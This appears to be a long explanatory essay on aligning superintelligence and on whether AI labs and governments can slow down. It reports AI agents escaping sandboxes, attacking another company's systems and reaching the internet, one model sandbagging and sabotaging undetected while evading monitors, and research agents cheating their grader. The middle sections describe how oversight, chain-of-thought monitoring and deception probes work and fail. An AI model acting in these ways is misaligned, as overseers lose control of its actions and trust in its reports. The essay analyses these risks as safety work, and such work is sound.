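If Anthropic is right about its pace, safety researchers may have only a few years left. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

### Why ordinary testing isn't enough

People would have to judge a superintelligence by work they couldn't fully understand. They would also have to judge it before it was strong enough to take control, when good behaviour would prove little. Pachocki treats this as a problem of generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations it has never met. He distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to do the task people set it, from value alignment, where it keeps to broad principles such as honesty when its instructions are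 unclear or the situation is new. Value alignment matters more for a superintelligence because nobody could write instructions for everything it might encounter.

Labs teach models values in two main ways. One is to reward a model during reinforcement learning for following written principles, usually with another AI as the grader. This works well on average, but only if training covers the right situations. The other is to train the model on texts that show good behaviour, so that it starts out with a good character. Pachocki warns that later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

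### The Superalignment programme

To align a superintelligence, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. It would then use a great deal of computing power to have such systems work out how to align their successors. The team needed a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge, and ways to search the resulting models for hidden problems. It also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its tests would detect them. Researchers elsewhere have continued much of this work since OpenAI disbanded the team.

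The team's best-known result is about training a strong model under weak supervision. Nobody can yet study people supervising a superintelligence, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the question is whether a strong model can exceed its supervisor's abilities when it learns from the supervisor's labels.

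First, the researchers taught the small model a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels and compared it with a copy that had learned from correct answers. They measured how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, its student 72%, and the copy with correct answers 80%, the share recovered is 60%.

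Collin Burns and colleagues on the team published the results in December 2023. GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, and performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. To achieve this, the researchers had to train it to favor its own confident answers when the supervisor disagreed. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

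Weak supervision works best when the strong model already has the right concept and the labels only need to identify it. Scattered mistakes in the labels then look like noise. But human supervisors also make consistent mistakes, such as confusing flattery with helpfulness, and a strong model can learn those as easily as it learns the task.

### Helping people to judge

Another approach, scalable oversight, is to give supervisors better tools, the simplest of which is an AI assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. But the experimenters could tell whether the help was working because they knew the correct answers, which often nobody would know when supervising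 a superintelligence.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Supporters hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Suppose the two systems disagree about whether a company's 500-page accounts are honest. One claims that the profits are false, the other asks where, and they narrow the dispute to a single invoice, which the judge can check without reading the rest.

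Debate can fail when an argument is too complicated. A dishonest debater might present 1,000 plausible steps, one of them wrong, and its opponent might be unable to tell which. If the judge has time to check only one step, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 1,000. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), theorists have proved guarantees for some forms of debate and have studied when debate still works despite such arguments.

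Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap between judge and system grows. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as chess players do. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

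1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)]

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. General ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots, does not translate exactly into skill at each game, so they fitted a separate curve for each role. From these curves they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed a chain of overseers, in which each model, once checked, helps to check a stronger one.

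| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do best, but its 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

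A chain of overseers helps mainly on tasks where catching cheating is easier than cheating. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at overseeing or at evading oversight, and that equally capable opponents have even chances. A single overseer facing a system 400 points ahead succeeds 9% of the time. If a model halfway between them is added, each of the two steps succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain works less than 6% of the time. If overseeing is easier, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, the single overseer succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%.

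These games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models played roles because researchers told them to. The results are also from early 2025. Encouragingly, greater general ability improved the overseers in Debate and Wargames but hardly helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponents more. Nobody knows which game is most like supervising a superintelligence, and the estimated success rates for oversight are far too low to rely on in any of them.

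### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also look at how a model reaches its answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a second model can read for signs of cheating. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize the chain of thought itself, so that training doesn't directly encourage a model to hide bad intentions there. In 2025, Pachocki and other researchers called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

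In March 2026, the ability to monitor AI models' reasoning still seemed fairly secure. OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Bishop (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that the models could not reliably comply. A model that can't follow such instructions will probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

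Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, or safety report, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

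These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra was better aligned than Sol. It was better at respecting security restrictions and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour.

The fall in monitorability makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and monitors caught 40, flags would halve even though misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. Monitors can also catch bad actions without relying on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that the improvement is real, but weaker monitoring makes it harder to verify.

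Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline:

1. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.
2. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
3. They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Astra's design may add to the problem in later models. It uses looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation before producing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. In November, Pachocki called for shared measures of progress and monitoring, according to People Matters'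 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability might help where written reasoning does not. As a model works, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas or intentions. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations h whether, for example, a statement is deceptive:

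P(deceptive) = 1 / [1 + e^−(w·h + b)]

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on statements they know to be honest or deceptive. The probe could flag a model's activations even when the model writes nothing suspicious.

But a probe learns from lies that researchers already recognize, and a superintelligence might deceive people in other ways. Also, if deception is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one action in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe raises about 100 false alarms for every deceptive action it catches. People would then need another way to tell which alarms are real, which is hard if they can't follow the superintelligence's work.

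Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience, because researchers can explain small mechanisms but not the behaviour of the whole system. He hopes to combine interpretability with chain-of-thought monitoring by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has agreed to place researchers at OpenAI to analyse its models during training.

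### When agents exceeded their authority

The incidents of 2026 showed why developers need these checks. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could keep working towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

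The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month showed how unevenly models can learn values. Pachocki notes that they had learned not to manipulate people and did not try to, but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of their training. They had apparently learned that rule without the principle behind it.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model got limited internet access during training on 20 September, despite OpenAI's attempts to isolate it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed in November that the company had held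 the model back.

None of this shows that the models sought power for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that training had rewarded them for finishing difficult tasks, and they treated restrictions as obstacles. The behaviour is still worrying, because the theoretical argument for misaligned goals predicts it whatever the final goal is. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its authorized scope, so the shelving also suggests that alignment does not improve steadily from one model to the next.

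OpenAI concluded from the July attack that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. It has since rebuilt its research systems and can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That will help only if somebody notices the problem in time. According to its technical report, OpenAI realized on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

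### Having AI do the research

Superalignment's central idea, an automated alignment researcher, is now partly real. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model, using one chip for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, then the agents shared what they had learned and tried again.

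The score combined three to five tests of the same problem. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed, and then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing one symptom. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

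On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, to longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers submitted 30, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

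Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The agents spent most of their effort testing their ideas and improving them, which the people could not do. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores differed only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The experiment shows that agents can search quickly for fixes once somebody has defined the problem and written the tests, but it does not show that they are better alignment researchers than people.

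A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some disguised a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded all of these attempts from their results. But the monitor, like the agents, ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed tricks that the agents would not recognize as cheating.

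Chen and colleagues then tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what Superalignment intended. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples, which is impressive, but the two models were just two points apart on the Epoch index, or about two months of recent progress. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extended training on other tasks.

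The agents could make progress because a computer could grade their work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more concerned about research that nobody can grade reliably, such as deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe. They describe three ways in which automated alignment research could fail:

- Misaligned agents sabotage it.
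- The agents and their human colleagues find no solution, and know that they haven't.
- The research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody notices.

They focus on undetected errors because these could occur even if the agents were honest, and would lead a company to deploy a dangerous system believing it was safe.

Safety work may also speed up less than other AI research because its experiments can take longer. One chip can run about 17,500 half-hour experiments in a year, but only about 120 if a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days. Chen and colleagues expect this delay to be a problem for the most serious failures, while feedback on capabilities remains easier to get.

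### Twenty generations

If each AI system helps to align the next, sound values have to survive every step. Suppose that each generation passes them on with an independent probability of 0.98. Over twenty generations, the chance that they survive is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

If each generation has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is only about 36%. To raise that to 99%, each generation would need about a 99.95% chance of success.

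Faster progress would make this worse. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" as the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. With a success rate of 0.98 per generation, the half-life is 34 generations. That is 17 years if a new generation appears every six months, but less than three years if automated research produces one every month. At that monthly pace, a success rate of 0.95 would give a half-life of about 14 months.

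The generations probably wouldn't be independent, though, and this could make the true odds better or worse.

| Assumption | Chance that values survive twenty generations |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently | 67% |
| Each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently | 36% |
| One method either works at every step (98% likely) or fails | 98% |
| Failure starts at 2% and becomes a tenth more likely with each generation | 30% |
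| Failure is 2% each time, but developers catch and correct nine in ten | 96% |

The odds are better if a method that works once is likely to work again, or if well-aligned systems find better methods for aligning their successors. They are worse if each generation is harder to judge than the last, or if small errors accumulate that no single test reveals. A misaligned system might also hide faults in its successor. The last row shows how much detecting failures helps, which is why it matters that models are becoming harder to monitor, even if they are also becoming better aligned.

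### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Many researchers at the labs think they can't solve alignment without building more capable models. Work on capable models produced both reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made early AI assistants usable, and chain-of-thought monitoring. Nobody could have tested the monitoring on models that didn't write out their reasoning. Pachocki also doubts that researchers will soon develop a satisfactory theory of generalization without help from more powerful AI.

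The opposing argument is that methods that work on today's models may fail on much stronger ones. Chain-of-thought monitoring also supports this argument. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, mainly so there would be no pressure to make it look good. Two years later, the company reported that it could rely on the method less and less. Chen and colleagues found that their fixes worked on models several times larger, but those models were still far too weak to gain anything by pretending.

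Both arguments are partly right, but together they favour caution more than speed. Researchers learn most from capable models that they can still monitor. Once monitoring starts to fail, a stronger model would make the remaining tests less reliable, so it makes sense to wait for better checks before training one. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other dangerous AI, which is a reason to worry about rivals but doesn't make the stronger models safer.

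### What a safety case would have to show

Industries such as nuclear power usually make this kind of decision with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

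In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

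A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not try. The first argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence, and the second is doubtful if people can't understand what the system is doing. The developer would therefore have to rely mainly on the system's values, which are the hardest thing to verify.

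Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, is now assessing claims of this kind inside OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six has four months to examine four of them:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
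4. Developers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Evidence for all four claims would be reassuring about a current model. For a superintelligence, evidence for the second and third would prove little, because a misaligned system might wait to act until it was likely to succeed. The fourth depends on monitoring methods that are already getting weaker. The first would help a great deal if researchers could show that a model reliably comes to value what its training rewards, but they can't yet.

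More tests can't rule out rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/n. Even after a perfect record on 54,000 tasks, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a system that took a million actions a day would fail about 55 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system can't tell the two apart.

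Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. American regulators want the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, as Engels and colleagues note. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because researchers do not understand its parts well enough to predict how the whole will behave.

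A convincing case that a superintelligence is safe would need a theory showing that its values hold in situations its developers could not test, including ones in which it could take control. If the system designs its successors, the case would also have to show that they inherit those values and that people could discover and correct a mistake before it spread. OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. If researchers need more powerful AI to find the theory, as Pachocki suspects, they will also have to make sure it isn't one of the convincing mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

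## Can companies and governments hold back?

A lab that waits for better safety checks gives its rivals time to overtake it. In 2025, Mint described Western and Chinese companies as convinced that others would press ahead if they paused, so they might as well do the same. Elon Musk launched xAI's chatbot Grok months after calling for a moratorium on such work. If this reasoning is right, the fourth condition fails, because competition keeps developers from being careful even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

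### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. They split the prize evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one is fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe, which would leave nobody with the prize. That chance is 5% if both labs are careful, 20% if one is fast and 40% if both are. If both are careful, each can therefore expect 95% of 50, or 47.5. The table shows what you can expect if you run one of the labs.

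| You | Your rival | If a catastrophe costs only the prize | If it costs each lab a further 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 72 | 32 |
| Careful | Fast | 8 | −32 |
| Fast | Fast | 30 | −50 |

In the third column, a lab does better by being fast, whatever its rival does, but if both are fast, each gets 30 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Either lab could truthfully say that it wants everyone to slow down and that it would lose by slowing down alone.

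The last column is for labs whose leaders expect to lose far more in a catastrophe than a prize they haven't won, perhaps because it would kill them. These labs do better by being careful, whatever their rivals do. Even if a lab is certain that its rival will be fast, joining in would double the chance of disaster for the sake of a larger share. The dilemma exists if the further loss the labs expect is below 110, and disappears above about 163. In between, each lab wants to be fast only if the other is careful, which gives both a reason to insist that they will never slow down.

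Whether the two labs hold back depends on the losses they take into account, and most victims of a catastrophe would work for neither. Courts could make a company pay for the harm it does, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Many AI leaders say the technology could kill everyone, yet they race to build it. Some may think their own speed adds little to the risk. Others may fear a rival's victory almost as much as a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a comparison between this fear and the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

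Suppose that, in addition to the loss of 200, a lab loses 50 if it falls behind a fast rival and there is no catastrophe. Being careful against a fast rival then gives −72, which is worse than the −50 from racing. Two careful labs still have no reason to speed up, so each lab should do what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a lab should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be. Evidence about what the other lab is doing would then help more than another warning about the danger.

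Holding back gets harder as the number of labs grows. Rendall and colleagues note that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 41%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each new frontier developer makes a coordinated pause more difficult.

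Labs could also make winning less valuable. If they agreed in advance to split the prize 55 to 45 when only one was fast, being careful would be the better choice even in the third column, by 47.5 to 44 against a careful rival and by 36 to 30 against a fast one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a related promise by developers to share any enormous profits. The promise would have to be credible, because the winner would have a strong incentive to break it.

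### What a lead can buy

Some people who worry about misalignment think it is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could give up part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. It could then, he argued, negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly, and that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. The size of the lead also limits any pause, since a lab that is three months ahead can stop for only three months in total before rivals that keep going catch up.

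A developer may find it hard to get far ahead of its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep a leading developer from rushing forward. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely, so the leader would have less reason to want an explosion.

The "Race to the Top" is a different argument for being near the front, but Amodei says in a footnote that it also works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. If he is right, a careful company could stay in second place, keep much of its influence on safety and put less pressure on everyone else to hurry.

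### Whether labs should know each other's progress

The best-known model of such a race suggests that disaster can become more likely when labs know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

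A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut costs it ε. The two effects balance when

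s = μ / (e · n)

or at complete safety, if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a small lead gives up nearly all its precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases.

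| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. The last row shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners is a good way to win. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks because it fears it is behind. When information is public, a team that sees it is well ahead can be careful.

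These results count against some proposals to publish more about AI progress, such as Pachocki's call for shared measures of it. But labs can no longer be completely ignorant of each other's progress, because they sell their models and anybody can test them. Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out regulators and agreements, and they acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. That trust matters because, in the two-lab game, a lab might have to be 80% sure that its rival would slow down to be willing to slow down itself.

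Evidence that a lab is keeping its safety promises should reassure its rivals, while news that it is about to overtake them may frighten them into hurrying. Inspectors could help by examining both kinds of information but telling other labs only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit. METR's report on Anthropic did not separate the two, so the important evidence it gave the public about Anthropic's pace also gave every competitor a reason to speed up.

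### What the companies promised and did

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Jan Leike said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because it published neither its total computing power nor the team's share. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had secured by 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company added chips. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew fourfold each year, the promised amount would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two.

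In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes the race argument part of its policy. Anyone could see the change because Anthropic publishes the policy, but nobody could test whether the company would have kept the original promise. If Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure, little was lost by withdrawing it, but the company also told rivals not to count on it to wait for them.

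OpenAI did pause training twice that summer and autumn. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again for 11 days after its September security incident, and used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI said that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

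These pauses show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks without collapsing. But they don't show that it would stop for the public's sake when its own systems were secure, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in fixing its systems. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to release.

OpenAI resumed training three weeks before it announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had slowed down because it thought OpenAI was still paused would have been wrong during that time. The same article reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told both groups it had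 patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model's pretraining is similarly hard to check. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company is still doing small-scale research and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after calling for a slower pace, including two from Anthropic in November.

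Other leaders have promised less. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Meta's Alexandr Wang had warned about superintelligence without promising that Meta would slow down or asking the government to require it to.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

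The Accord's main advantage is that the companies signed it together, so none had to go first. An auditor could also check some things that outsiders can't, such as whether a company follows its own procedures. But the Accord covers how companies supervise their work, so a company could meet every term while building superintelligence as fast as it can. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The Accord's effect may depend heavily on whether the force publishes what the auditors find.

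### What shareholders want

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which gave it another reason to release models quickly. More than 80% of its revenue in the September quarter came from models less than six months old (Grandhi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*). It will also have to make many of its payments for computing power even if demand falls short (Goel, *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*).

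A short delay wouldn't necessarily ruin an AI company. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October, or $1.6 billion a week. If a six-week delay sent a tenth of that revenue to competitors while it lasted, it would cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion. If those customers never came back, the company would lose about $8 billion a year. A delay is therefore riskier for Anthropic if its rivals don't delay too.

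Outside shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to go faster, because its seven founders kept just over half the votes. As a public benefit corporation, it must also weigh its mission against profit. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

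The pressure might instead come from inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of its seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. In Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, in which the founders and employees might unite against the trust. Each founder's stake is worth over $20 billion, and employees together hold about $232 billion in shares.

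Investors have shown little sign so far of punishing caution. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and told investors that this may have cost it revenue. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, investors still ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic had to sell. The shares also rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay in pretraining. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors have not yet faced a year-long pause in which a rival overtook Anthropic.

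### Washington and Beijing

Even if American companies agreed to slow down, they could still cite China as a reason not to. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to win such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit from the claim that there is a race. But this evidence is mostly about China's public behaviour, and a secret programme would be harder to detect. They are on safer ground when they conclude that China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was.

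American policy has been inconsistent. The government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government isn't always racing. It may also mean that the government sometimes values chip sales more than its lead in AI. Export controls could give American labs more time to be careful, but they don't require the labs to use it that way. They are easier to verify than a promise about software because inspectors can count chips. However, they will matter less if better algorithms let developers build superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

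After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If one country's agents attacked the other's computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the channel could stop the mistake from looking like an act of war. But it doesn't slow AI development, and the public may never learn whether either government uses it honestly.

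Going further would be difficult even if both governments wanted to. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains that joint safety research might help a rival build more capable AI or reveal military secrets. For example, researchers need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate how badly an AI could damage it. Governments could start with questions that reveal less, such as how to confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model. MIRI's draft treaty depends on that kind of inspection. Such inspections could also lead both labs to be careful in the version of the two-lab game where each fears falling behind.

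### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue and can order a model off the European market. California, Illinois and New York also have binding laws. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules.

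Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework, but not whether the company follows it. Whistleblowers and incident reports can help, although a company can only report the incidents it notices. These laws also leave companies free to train more capable models as fast as they like.

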